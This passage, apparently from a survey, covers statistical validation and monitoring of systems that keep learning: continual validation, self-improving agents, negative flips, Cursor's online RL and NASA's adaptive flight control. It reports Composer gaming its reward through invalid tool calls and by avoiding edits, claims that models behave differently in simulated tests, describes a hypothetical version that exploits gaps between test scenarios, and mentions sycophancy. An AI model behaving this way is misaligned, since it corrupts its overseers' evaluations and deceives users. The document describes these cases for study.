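The first update receives about 0.0024, the second 0.0006 and the tenth 0.000024. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the shares of an endless series of updates add up to exactly 0.004. An update uses up its share whether or not it passes. Otherwise a developer could keep resubmitting a bad version, with the same chance of approval each time, until it passed.

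With a smaller share, the validator needs stronger evidence. Suppose a version makes 380 false claims in 10,000 simulated data sets, an error rate of 3.8%. If it is the first update, the upper bound on its error rate is about 4.4% and it passes, but if it is the tenth, the bound is about 4.7% and it fails. The developer would then need more simulated data to get it approved.

#### Two bounds

Those figures come from the direct bound, which uses only the new version's false claims. The validator also calculates a paired bound, which starts from a known limit on the reference analysis's error rate. It then adds an upper bound on how often the new version makes a false claim that the reference analysis does not, and subtracts a lower bound on how often the reference analysis makes a false claim that the new version does not. Each bound uses half of δ_r, and the validator takes the lower one.

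The paired bound requires far fewer data sets when an update changes little. If the reference analysis has an error rate of 0.040 and the first update adds no false claims, 1,414 data sets per scenario are enough to approve it. Testing a version with the same error rate from scratch takes 28,008 for a 90% chance of approval. Even at the thousandth update, the paired bound needs only 4,050. Every version must also meet the same α′, so losses cannot keep rising from one version to the next.

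#### The lifetime theorem

The main theorem states that, however many updates there are and however the developer chooses them,

P(a version ever passes with an error rate above α′ in a tested scenario) ≤ δ₀ + δ₁ + δ₂ + … = δ

A version that is too error-prone exceeds α′ in at least one scenario. It can pass only if the upper bound in that scenario falls below its true error rate, which happens with probability at most δ_r. This holds whatever the developer learned from earlier tests, because the validator draws the data after the freeze. Adding these probabilities over all updates, plus δ₀ for the chance that the limit on the reference analysis was wrong, gives δ. Extra scenarios do not increase this total, because a bad version has to pass every one of them.

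### Two experiments

Sun, Zeng and Wang tried the method on two agents. One analyses bioequivalence studies, which compare how much of a drug reaches the body from two products. The other decides whether an online shop should launch a new feature after a 14-day trial on some of its users. For both agents, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and the researchers ran each approval method 20 times.

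The study compared continual validation with four alternatives. The first approved every update, and the second tested each update on the same stored studies. The third approved an update if there was good evidence that it increased power. The fourth, Learn then Test, evaluated a fixed set of configurations once, before the first update. Attainable power is the power reached by an ideal approver, which has almost exact values for each version's error rate and power and accepts only valid improvements.

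| Approval method | Drug studies: runs with an error rate above 0.05 | Drug studies: attainable power kept | Feature launches: runs with an error rate above 0.05 | Feature launches: attainable power kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | 100% | – | 60% | – |
| Evidence of more power | 100% | – | 95% | – |
| Same stored studies | 20% | – | 0% | 98% |
| Learn then Test | 0% | 52% | 0% | 80% |
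| Continual validation | 0% | 82% | 0% | 96% |

Without validation, error rates reached 0.098 in the drug studies and 0.183 in the feature launches. With continual validation, they were at most 0.045 and 0.044. Requiring evidence of more power was worse than no validation in the feature launches, where one version reached an error rate of 0.817. This happened even though the test worked as designed, because claiming success more often increases both power and false claims.

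In one run, the developer proposed checking the shop's results every day and launching as soon as one was good, which raised the error rate to 0.17. After the validator rejected this, the developer devised a rule that allowed early launches only on very strong evidence. Of the 30 updates that continual validation rejected in the feature launches, 28 really were above the validation level and the other two were just below it.

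The stored studies did well in the feature launches and kept slightly more power than continual validation. Every harmful update in those launches went wrong in a scenario the stored studies covered. In the drug studies, harmful updates went wrong in scenarios that the stored set lacked. The difference therefore came from which scenarios the tests covered, and the experiments provide little evidence about the danger of reusing test cases.

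Twenty runs without a failure are too few to confirm a lifetime risk of 0.005. Even if the true risk over ten rounds were 13%, 20 runs would have a 6% chance of showing no failures. The guarantee is supported by the theorem, and the experiments mainly show that approval can be strict without stopping progress. "Power kept" is a relative measure. In the run with the shop's daily checks, the final version had a power of only 0.21, so it would have launched about one in five of the features that worked.

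### Other guarantees

Thomas and colleagues proposed an earlier kind of safety test in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). Sun, Zeng and Wang describe it as a high-confidence test that evaluates a candidate against a stated constraint at a chosen confidence level. This suits a single decision, but if a team repeats the test at 95% confidence for every update, the chance of a mistake grows, as in the example of the 20 bad updates. Even at 99.5% confidence, the chance of approving at least one bad update exceeds one half after 139 bad updates. Continual validation solves this by giving each new test a smaller share of a fixed error budget.

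Several methods from 2025 and 2026 apply related ideas to agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools or code. They usually test whether a new version is better than the current one, and they differ in which mistakes they limit.

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) limits the error in each decision separately. It uses what statisticians call an anytime-valid test, which works like a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of money and repeatedly stakes part of it on the new version beating the old one on the next case. If the new version is no better, no betting strategy is expected to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every case and approve the new version as soon as the money reaches 20 units, with an error probability of at most 5%.

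Shawn found that a correction across rounds was unnecessary and sometimes missed real improvements because it was too cautious. The forest experiment partly supports this. With 2,000 test cases, a simplified form of the *PACE* test made only four false replacements in about 190. Most bad candidates are clearly worse than the current version and pass far less than 5% of the time. But a team that relies on this has to trust its developers not to produce many borderline versions, and *PACE* offers no guarantee for the run as a whole.

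*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the probability of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful, and it replaces the proof with a statistical test and a shrinking error budget. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines such a budget with anytime-valid tests and a correction for the way an edit changes the agent's own working conditions. Sengupta states that the separate statistical parts are established but that he has not proved the combination safe.

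Strict control of updates can stop learning altogether. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) compared several methods on question answering and programming in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, with 200 validation examples for each task. Over 30 runs, one variant of Wu and colleagues' method accepted no updates, and another accepted three. With so few examples, hardly any improvement was large enough to prove.

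Gao and colleagues propose a looser limit in their method, TRUST. It controls the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptable, so a team can accept some bad updates if it also accepts many good ones. When any version with a higher validation score was accepted, 45.59% of accepted updates did not improve performance on new cases, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. The average gain was also slightly higher with TRUST, at 24.8 percentage points against 23.6.

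The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. In the experiments, TRUST counted an update as unacceptable only if it lost at least 10 percentage points against the current version, and it allowed up to 30% of accepted updates to be unacceptable. Ten updates that each lost nine points would not violate the guarantee, so it permits severe creep, although none appeared in the experiments. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing validation examples, and Gao and colleagues have no way to determine the size of that correction from data.

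| Method | What it limits | What each update has to beat or meet |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence safety test | The chance that one bad update passes | A stated constraint |
| *PACE* | The chance that one bad update passes | The current version |
| Statistical Gödel Machines | The chance of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement | The current version |
| REUSE | The chance of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement | The current version |
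| TRUST | The expected share of accepted updates that lose too much | The current version, minus a margin |
| Continual validation | The chance of ever approving a version above the limit | A fixed limit in every scenario |

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, raise a different concern, about agents that can enlarge their own models. Learning theory offers guarantees that good performance on enough training examples will carry over to new cases, whatever the data look like. The paper shows that these guarantees still hold under self-modification only if there is a limit on the capacity of the models the agent can reach. Capacity is roughly how many different patterns a model can fit. The paper recommends accepting a change only if it improves validation results by a margin and keeps capacity under a cap. Continual validation does not need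 the cap, because new data can test a frozen version of any size, but an agent without a cap may produce many versions that look good in training and then fail.

### Outside the simulated conditions

The theorem about continual validation covers only the scenarios that the validator simulates, so Sun, Zeng and Wang also tested the approved versions of the drug agent in 690 other scenarios. Error rates stayed at or below 0.05 in at least 666 of them. The highest rate was 0.058. All the exceptions occurred in data from two studies that the validator had not used, in scenarios where volunteers dropped out for reasons connected with their results. The excess is small, but the new scenarios came from the same researchers and resembled the old ones, so they may be easier than the unexpected conditions a real agent would face.

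A developer who knows the validator's fixed scenarios can also exploit the gaps between them. The scenarios used 24, 36 or 48 volunteers, so a version could copy the reference analysis for those study sizes and report equivalence for every other size. It would pass the test but have an error rate of 100% in a study of 30 people.

To prevent this, the validator can draw extra scenarios at random after each freeze. If it draws about 580 at the first update, rising to 1,962 at the thousandth, there is at least a 99% probability that every approved version meets the limit in all but 1% of the scenarios that could be drawn, weighted by their likelihood. In a further experiment with the drug agent, random scenarios led the validator to reject 12 updates that raised the error rate for untested numbers of volunteers, and the agent still kept 79% of attainable power.

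Someone still has to decide what the random draw can produce. If it never includes dropout related to results, no number of draws will reveal the errors such dropout causes, and the remaining 1% could all belong to one rare group of patients. The guarantee also assumes that real data follow the same distribution as simulated data, and that the agent can't tell them apart. Sun, Zeng and Wang acknowledge that the studies they build by resampling real volunteers may include the same person twice. This doesn't happen in real studies, so an agent that detected the duplicates could behave well only during tests.

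The mathematics of a drug trial is simple enough for a computer to simulate thousands of realistic trials in which the right answer is known. Nobody can simulate X-rays of future patients with the same confidence, so the maker of the pneumonia classifier would need real, newly confirmed cases for each monthly update. A single test at the 5% level needs about 1,800 patients with pneumonia to show that sensitivity is at least 0.90, with a 90% chance of approving a version whose true sensitivity is 0.92. If the maker divides the 5% equally among twelve updates, each test needs about 3,200, and more if some of the 5% is reserved for specificity and for patients over 75. At a prevalence of 10%, 3,200 cases means 32,000 emergency patients a month, far more than three departments are likely to X-ray. The maker would have to update the classifier less often, accept a wider margin or find more hospitals.

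## Test suites that change with the system

Extra test cases make an error estimate more precise, but they don't help if they leave out something the system has begun to do. A team writes its test suite, the list of cases it runs on every version, around what the system does at the time. If an agent later writes its own tools, as some agents in *SEABench* did, no case in the old suite will test them. Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues (2020) add in *The scenario coevolution paradigm* that a learning system's abilities may not grow the way test designers have learned to expect from software written by people.

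A test suite can also leak into training. Suppose a system fails 40 of 200 test cases and the team trains it on those 40. Its score may rise from 80% to 100% while its error rate on new cases of the same kind stays near 20%. The team can still use the 200 cases to check whether later learning breaks something that now works, but the score no longer measures how well the system handles new cases.

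### Scenario coevolution

Gabor and colleagues propose that the test suite and the system should develop as opponents. The suite keeps looking for cases that the system handles badly, and the system keeps learning to handle them. They call this scenario coevolution. A scenario has four parts:

c = (X, Y, g, f)

X is a situation, Y is what the system does in it, g records whether the system meets its goal, and f is its score. The pool of scenarios can include behaviour observed in an earlier version, tests the system has already passed, formal constraints, users' requirements, and predictions of how the system should behave.

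The pool of scenarios grows throughout development. Developers or a search program add ones that are hard for the current version, and the system trains on them. The search then starts again, because scenarios that were hard for the old version may be easy for the new one. Developers also keep the earlier scenarios that are still valid and rerun them on each new version.

The formal definition is looser than this advice. One scenario counts as at least as hard as another if it requires success whenever the other does and its required score is at least as high. For every old scenario, a new suite must contain one that is at least as hard. But the two scenarios don't have to concern the same situation, so a team could satisfy the definition by replacing a fog test with an equally hard ice test. Only the separate advice to keep old scenarios prevents this loss of coverage.

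Gabor and colleagues recommend that the final test before release use cases that overlap as little as possible with the evolving pool. They admit that complete separation would duplicate much of the work and that independent data are usually scarce.

### A robot in a simulated factory

*Scenario Co-Evolution for Reinforcement Learning on a Grid World Smart Factory Domain* (Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues, 2019) tests the idea on a robot that carries five items between workstations on a 7 × 8 grid. The robot gains 100 points for each valid pick-up or delivery. It loses 1 point for each move, 50 for an invalid pick-up or delivery and 100 for a collision. Scenarios differ only in the positions of four obstacles.

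The software works as follows:

1. Generate 500 random layouts, leaving out any that make the task impossible.
2. Evolve them for 500 generations by combining layouts, moving obstacles and adding a few random layouts. In each generation, keep the 500 on which the current robot scores lowest.
3. Train the robot once on each of the 500 layouts.
4. Return to step 2 with the improved robot.

The researchers compared this robot with one that trained on random layouts. They tested both on 1,000 separately generated random layouts. After the same number of training runs, the robot with the evolving pool scored higher and completed the task more often, although the test layouts were not especially hard. Evolution takes extra computing time, and when both robots had the same total computing time, the advantage in average score was slight.

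The researchers assumed that neither robot had seen the test layouts. But 50 free squares allow only about 230,000 layouts, so roughly 4% of the test layouts would have appeared by chance among 10,000 random training runs. This overlap would have helped the robot trained on random layouts, so it can't explain the result.

They also gave that robot the 100 hardest layouts from the pool. It did much worse on them than on 100 random layouts, with many scores far below zero. The search had therefore found layouts that were hard in general, and such cases can remain useful when a new version replaces the one the search ran against.

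However, harder layouts tended to displace those the robot had already mastered, so this pool was poorly suited to detecting forgetting. The factory was also unusually easy to test, because nothing in it was random and a program could immediately check whether the robot had succeeded.

Programmers already used evolutionary search to generate tests for fixed software, with tools such as EvoSuite. For robots, running a simulator on each candidate test takes a lot of computation. In *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing*, Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) try to reduce this computation by adding a learning agent to the search and training it on approximate rewards that are easier to compute.

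### Counting what an update breaks

Searching for new failures doesn't replace regression testing of old successes, and an average score is a poor regression test. Suppose two versions of a classifier each score 90% on the same 1,000 cases, but the new version fixes 50 of the old version's 100 errors and breaks 50 of its 900 correct answers. The change in accuracy is

(fixed − broken)/n = (50 − 50)/1,000 = 0

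while the negative flip rate, the share of previously correct answers that are now wrong, is 50/900, or 5.6%. Dividing by all 1,000 cases would give 5%, so a limit on negative flips has to state which denominator it uses. Two versions that both score 90% could differ by anything from no negative flips to 100.

Users may notice the 50 new errors more than the 50 corrections. A doctor who has learned which X-rays the classifier handles well will check those less carefully.

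Yan and colleagues studied negative flips in image classifiers in 2021, and Xie and colleagues extended the work to language models the same year. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured negative flips across five real updates to open language models. Each cell below gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the negative flip rate as a share of the old version's correct answers.

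| Update | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MBPP (short programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1; 29.3% | +3.1; 2.6% | +2.8; 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6; 29.1% | +4.8; 8.1% | +2.2; 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8; 28.3% | +12.7; 23.6% | +9.4; 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2; 27.4% | +9.2; 4.2% | +8.5; 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2; 24.7% | +35.6; 4.9% | +15.0; 12.9% |

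Gemma's score on the exam questions rose by 14.2 points, yet the new version got wrong about a quarter of the questions the old version had answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The old versions of the models tested got only 28% to 42% of the exam questions right, and such flips were more common where the old version had been unsure. The models were also small, released between December 2023 and April 2025, and tested without extended reasoning, so the rates may not apply to the largest models of 2026.

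Chance also affects the count because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each version 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, repeating each question ten times, and adapted a method that clinical psychologists use to tell whether a patient has really changed. If one version answers a question correctly nine times out of ten and the next version only six, the drop is about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it.

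For the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, Cacioli found no reliable change on 79% of the questions. More than half of all questions were uninformative because their scores were already at the bottom or top of the scale. Of the remaining questions, 34% improved and 28% got worse, although overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Asking each question once missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions. A team that blocks releases when individual test results change should therefore run at least its most important cases more than once.

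A flip in one component doesn't always change the final answer. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines systems in which a search program finds passages for a language model to read. Replacing the search program sometimes lost the relevant passage, but only 15% to 21% of these losses turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The share was low because the language model had already been wrong in most of these cases. Where it had been right, the replacement made 76 of 79 answers wrong. A better language model would have more correct answers to lose, so the same search upgrade could cause more errors.

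### Reducing negative flips

A team can build the limit into training. In the approach of Xie and colleagues, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes it, the developer looks for weights θ that

minimise L(θ) subject to NFR(θ) ≤ ρ

where L is the training error, NFR is the negative flip rate and ρ is the highest rate allowed, which may be zero. A count of flips, like accuracy, doesn't show which way to adjust the weights, so Xie and colleagues replace the limit with a distillation term, which penalises the new version for departing from the old one's outputs. In simplified form, training minimises L(θ) + λD(θ), where D measures the difference in outputs and λ sets the penalty. This no longer guarantees that the rate stays below ρ, and a large λ can preserve the old version's mistakes along with its correct answers.

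Other methods address particular causes. When a classifier gains new categories, the gap between its scores for the correct category and the next best one tends to shrink, so small changes can change its answer. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes preserving that gap for the old categories, but warns that the classifier may then learn the new ones less well. For language models, Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) train an adapter that makes a new version more compatible with the old one.

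Developers can also keep the old version and use it for some requests, but choosing which ones is difficult. In the example with 50 fixed and 50 broken cases, sending a random tenth of requests to the old version would restore about five correct answers and lose about five others. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that predict which answers an update will break, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two versions' outputs. No signal worked best for every task and update.

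Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old version, with mixed results. This repaired 29% of Gemma's flips on 164 programming problems and raised its accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three problems. It repaired 31% of Llama's flips on MBPP but lost as many correct answers as it restored. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a team choosing in advance might do worse.

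### New versions every few hours

Cursor, a code editor, updates some of its models several times a day using data from its users. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, Tab gains 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and gets 0 for suggesting nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

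0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so a suggestion pays off only if its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next step. The company calls this online learning, but it is periodic retraining at a very short interval.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. The account mentions no regression test between training and release.

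*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop, with a release check, for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. The company collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then runs the new version on several test suites, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

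In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. The company had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. The company corrected this by counting those examples as failures.

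In another case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until the company noticed and changed the reward. A test suite that scored only the quality of edits could have shown an improvement, because Composer was avoiding the riskiest ones. To detect the problem, the suite would also have had to measure how often Composer made edits.

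Five hours is enough for any check that a computer can score quickly, including fixed test suites, repeated runs of important cases and counts of negative flips. It is also enough for a short A/B test if users react immediately. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so 1% of its traffic is about 170,000 requests an hour. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source reconstruction of the loop, releases a new version only if it beats the original's acceptance rate in such a test. But acceptance is a narrow measure, and OpenAI's A/B test favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o.

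The cycle is too short for careful human testing or any measure that takes days to collect. A team could run these checks on a frozen version once a week while releases continue, but users might then be exposed to a fault for several days before anyone finds it.

Frequent releases also speed up creep. One release every five hours is about 1,750 a year. If each release lost 0.01 percentage points, which is too little for any test suite to detect, the losses would add up to 17.5 points over the year. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether they compare each version with a fixed reference version.

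In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulated one. He gives no measurements, but if he is right, good results on an offline suite of simulated tests may not carry over to users.

### Comparing versions when the test changes

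Scores are hard to compare when the test suite changes. Suppose the reference version scores 80% in January and the current version scores 70% in June on a harder suite. The difference could come from the system, the suite or both. Regulators and customers have good reason to distrust a developer who can change the suite whenever results are poor.

Keeping a fixed core of tests beside the changing part solves much of this problem. The team runs every version on the core, so the core scores form a continuous record. The team can also run the reference version on June's changing part. If it scores 60% there, the current version's 70% is an improvement. This requires a working copy of the reference version, which a company may not have if its supplier has withdrawn the model.

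Even then, the comparison is unfair if the team chose the new cases because the current version fails them. The reference version will tend to do better on these cases because nobody searched for its failures. The selected tests in *SEABench* had the same bias. The changing part of the suite therefore needs a random sample of recent cases as well as the hard cases found by searching.

Different cases can serve different purposes, as long as the team keeps them apart:

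| Cases | Source | May the system train on them? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected cases | Repaired failures and behaviour that must never break | Yes | Detecting negative flips |
| Fixed core | Random sample collected at approval | No | Comparing all versions under the original conditions |
| Recent sample | Random cases from current use | Only after the test | Estimating current performance |
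| Hard cases | Search for failures of the current version | Yes | Finding faults to repair |

The fixed core of the test suite also becomes less useful as conditions change and developers learn from repeated results. A team can replace it and still compare results over time by running the same frozen versions of the system on the old and new cores. If the reference version scores 92% on the old core and 88% on the new one, a later version that scores 88% on the new core has not declined.

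## Monitoring the learning process in adaptive flight control

A flight controller that learns in flight keeps changing without a pause for testing, but engineers can monitor the learning as it happens and disconnect the learner if something goes wrong. Researchers developed several such monitors for NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, which put neural networks into the controls of a modified F-15 fighter. NASA wanted the aircraft to stay controllable after damage that nobody had planned for.

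### Two controllers for a damaged aircraft

One failure NASA studied was a jammed stabilator. Stabilators are movable tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose (pitch) and help tilt the wings (roll). If one jams, pulling back on the stick produces half the expected pitching force and also rolls the aircraft. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) found that the unwanted roll was stronger than the pitch the pilot had asked for.

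Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues describe the project's first controller in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*. One neural network, trained before the flight, predicts how the undamaged aircraft behaves. Other software uses sensor readings to estimate how the aircraft is behaving now. Damage makes the prediction and the estimate differ, and a second network learns the differences during the flight. Slides by Bosworth show that this design uses its updated estimates to recalculate the control law's settings.

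The second controller, which NASA flew in 2006, does not try to work out what has changed. A reference model calculates how an aircraft with good handling would respond to the pilot, and a conventional control law moves the surfaces to match that response. If a gap remains, three small networks add corrections, one each for pitch, roll and yaw (turning the nose left or right). Each correction is a weighted sum of inputs such as the pilot's command and the current error. Every 0.0125 seconds, the software changes each weight by

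Δw = −G e b Δt

where e is the error signal, b is the input that the weight multiplies, Δt is the time step and G is the learning gain, which sets how fast the network learns. The full rule also has a damping term.

The engineers restrained this learning by capping the size of each weight and giving the network dead zones, which are ranges of small errors that it ignores. To set the dead zones, they measured the errors in moderately aggressive simulated flying and added 20%.

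### Novelty in the incoming data

Liu and colleagues built their monitors for the first controller. One of them checks the data before the network learns from them. It uses support vector data description, a method that finds the smallest sphere containing the data from normal flight. If the sphere has centre a and radius R, a new data point z counts as novel when

‖z − a‖² > R²

Flight data rarely fill a sphere, so the software replaces ordinary distance with a measure of similarity that lets the boundary follow the shape of the data. The method needs examples only of normal flight, an advantage because nobody can list every way an aircraft might fail. Engineers must choose how far from the centre a point may lie. With a larger limit, the software raises fewer alarms but misses more failures.

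The researchers trained the detector on 800 data points from 40 seconds of simulated normal flight. They tested it on two simulated ten-second flights, each with a failure halfway through. In one, the left stabilator stuck at 3 degrees, and in the other, the aircraft lost half of its right aileron, a wing surface that controls roll. The detector gave its highest scores after each failure, and the scores were higher for the damaged aileron, which was the more serious fault.

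Liu and colleagues report no rates of missed failures or false alarms, and two failures would be too few to estimate them. Forty seconds of normal flight is also a small sample, so a harmless manoeuvre missing from it could look as novel as a broken aileron.

The controller has to learn from damage it has never encountered, so the monitor cannot block all novel data. But the controller should not learn from every gust or burst of sensor noise. The detector in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* separates brief disturbances from failures by how large the novelty is and how long it lasts. In tests based on the F-15, it filtered out the disturbances and detected the failures. Waiting to see whether novelty lasts also delays learning after real damage. At 20 data points a second, a detector that waits for ten novel points in a row delays learning by half a second.

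### Convergence of the learning

The second kind of monitor checks whether the network is stabilizing. It relies on Lyapunov analysis, in which engineers look for a function V that assigns a number to each state of the system. V must be zero at the desired state and positive at every other nearby state, and it must never increase as the system changes. For a ball rolling in a bowl, energy can serve as V, because friction reduces it until the ball rests at the bottom.

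Take a learner with a single weight w, whose correct value is w*. Its error is e = w − w*, and each learning step removes a fraction η of the error, so the next error is e′ = (1 − η)e. With V = e², the change in V at each step is

V′ − V = (1 − η)²e² − e² = −η(2 − η)e²

This is negative whenever η is between 0 and 2 and some error remains, so the weight converges to w* from any starting point. With η at 0.5, V falls to a quarter of its value at each step. With η at 2.5, every correction overshoots so far that V more than doubles. With η at exactly 2, the weight alternates between two values and V stays constant. Engineers call that case stable in the sense of Lyapunov because the error does not grow, even though the system never learns anything. Asymptotic stability is a stronger condition, which also requires the error to shrink towards zero.

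Engineers can apply the method without solving the system's equations, but Jacklin and colleagues warn that it is difficult to use on realistic aerospace systems. Even a successful analysis may prove only that the error will eventually stay within some limit, without giving the size of that limit or the time needed to reach it. A controller for a damaged aircraft may have only a few seconds to learn, and raising the learning gain to speed up learning can make it unstable.

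The calculation above also assumes that w* is constant. Damage to the aircraft changes w*, so e and V jump even if the learning rule is sound. Liu and colleagues therefore calculate V during flight as well as analysing it beforehand. They cannot use the true error, because nobody knows the correct weights for a damaged aircraft. Their network is a map whose nodes spread out to match the shape of the incoming data, so they compare distances within the map with distances in the data. They use four such measures because each responds more strongly to some failures than to others.

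None of the four measures showed a large spike until the stabilator stuck, when all four spiked at once. They returned almost to zero within about 50 data points, or 2.5 seconds, which meant that the network had fitted the new data. Recovery took longer after the damage to the aileron. The network's output was not trustworthy while the measures were high, so such a monitor is useful only if something else can fly the aircraft in the meantime.

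A low V does not show that the network has learned the right thing. If a faulty sensor gives consistent but wrong readings, the network can fit them perfectly and V will be close to zero. Only a check on the data could reveal the fault, which is one reason to combine the two monitors. Both simulated failures were also sudden, and a control surface that gradually lost its effect might never produce a clear spike.

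### Confidence in the output

The third kind of monitor attaches a confidence measure to each of the network's outputs. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* calls this measure the validity index and also analyses how much the outputs vary over time. Suppose a network outputs a correction of 0.30 twice. The first time, its recent outputs ranged from 0.29 to 0.31, and the second time, from 0.10 to 0.50. A controller could apply the first correction in full and hold back the second. But a network can be consistently wrong, so low variation is weak evidence that a correction is right.

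The researchers introduced the validity index because Lyapunov monitors did not suit one of the two learning designs they studied. In the first design, the network trains on one new data point in every control cycle, and the monitors are tuned to detect rapid changes in this process. In the second, the network collects data in a buffer and trains on it all at once. The researchers found stability monitors ineffective for this design. They concluded that the choice of monitors depends on how a system learns, and that no single measurement is likely to show reliably that an adaptive system is working correctly.

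Wilkinson and colleagues describe "model-free" controllers, which combine estimation and control in a single process. These controllers need little prior knowledge of the aircraft, but they produce few intermediate results that engineers could monitor.

### A limiter for flight

The NASA team that flew the second controller protected the aircraft with a simpler check on the output. The networks ran on a single experimental computer with no backup, and a fault there could have driven a control surface hard to one side. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe this check, which they call a floating limiter, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*.

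The limiter has fixed outer boundaries and disengages the research system as soon as a command crosses one. A narrower window inside these boundaries moves slowly to stay centred on the command. The network can change its command at any speed within the window. A command that reaches the window's edge can move only as fast as the window does, and if it stays there, the research system disengages. The network can therefore make a large correction for a stuck surface, but only slowly. The team judged the limiter effective, but it restricts the size and speed of commands and does not test whether they help the pilot.

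The team also wanted to monitor the stress on the airframe, because a controller that compensates for a stuck surface uses the other surfaces in unusual combinations. An existing model predicted 45 loads across the aircraft, but it needed more memory than the flight computer had, so the team ran it on the ground and planned only manoeuvres in which the predicted load was at most 70% of the design limit. Actual loads mostly stayed below that level but reached 84% on the ailerons. Bomben and colleagues concluded that the model would have been too inaccurate to use on board even with enough memory. They had to keep adjusting its limits after flights, and with the model on board, each adjustment would have required changing and retesting the flight software.

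### What happened in the air

Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft while software held the left stabilator still, either at its normal position for steady flight or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). These are their ratings for holding a precise position:

| Position of stuck stabilator | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
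|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | A | 5 on the first flight, 3 on a later one | 3 |
| Normal | B | 4 | Pitch 4, roll 7 |
| −2° | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° | B | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 7 |
| −4° | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° | B | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 4 |

Pilot A said that with the network on and the stabilator at −2°, the aircraft felt less sluggish and more like the undamaged one. Measurements were consistent with this and also showed about 30% less unwanted roll. In both cases that Pilot B rated 7, however, the aircraft began to rock from side to side as he tried to correct it, which engineers call pilot-induced oscillation.

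To find the cause after the flight, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes held the weights recorded at the end of each run fixed in a mathematical model of the aircraft. They traced the unusual roll response mainly to one weight in the pitch network, which fed roll measurements into the pitch command. Setting it to zero in the model made the roll response more normal but let sideways stick movements disturb the pitch again. Changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to its limit of −0.50 restored the roll response with no apparent drawback.

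The dead zone had kept the network from making that change. Formation flying is mainly a pitch task, and even during the oscillation the roll errors stayed too small for the network to learn from. The roll weights barely moved, so a monitor that checked only for convergence would probably have raised no alarm. The flights did not test this because the Lyapunov monitors had been built for a different network.

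Removing the dead zone would make the network more likely to fit sensor noise. Jacklin and colleagues warn that a learning controller risks fitting noise when it performs well, because its commands then hardly change, and that it may gradually lose what it has learned. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommend a smaller dead zone but caution against making the system too sensitive.

Results from other tests were also mixed. In one, the team reduced the aircraft's stability by changing how its canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, moved. With the network on, both pilots gave better ratings for precise formation flying, and for Pilot A the oscillation disappeared. In another test, Pilot B tracked an aircraft through a hard turn with the stabilator stuck at −2°. His ratings for precise aiming were worse with the network on, going from 2.5 in pitch and 3 in roll to 6 in both.

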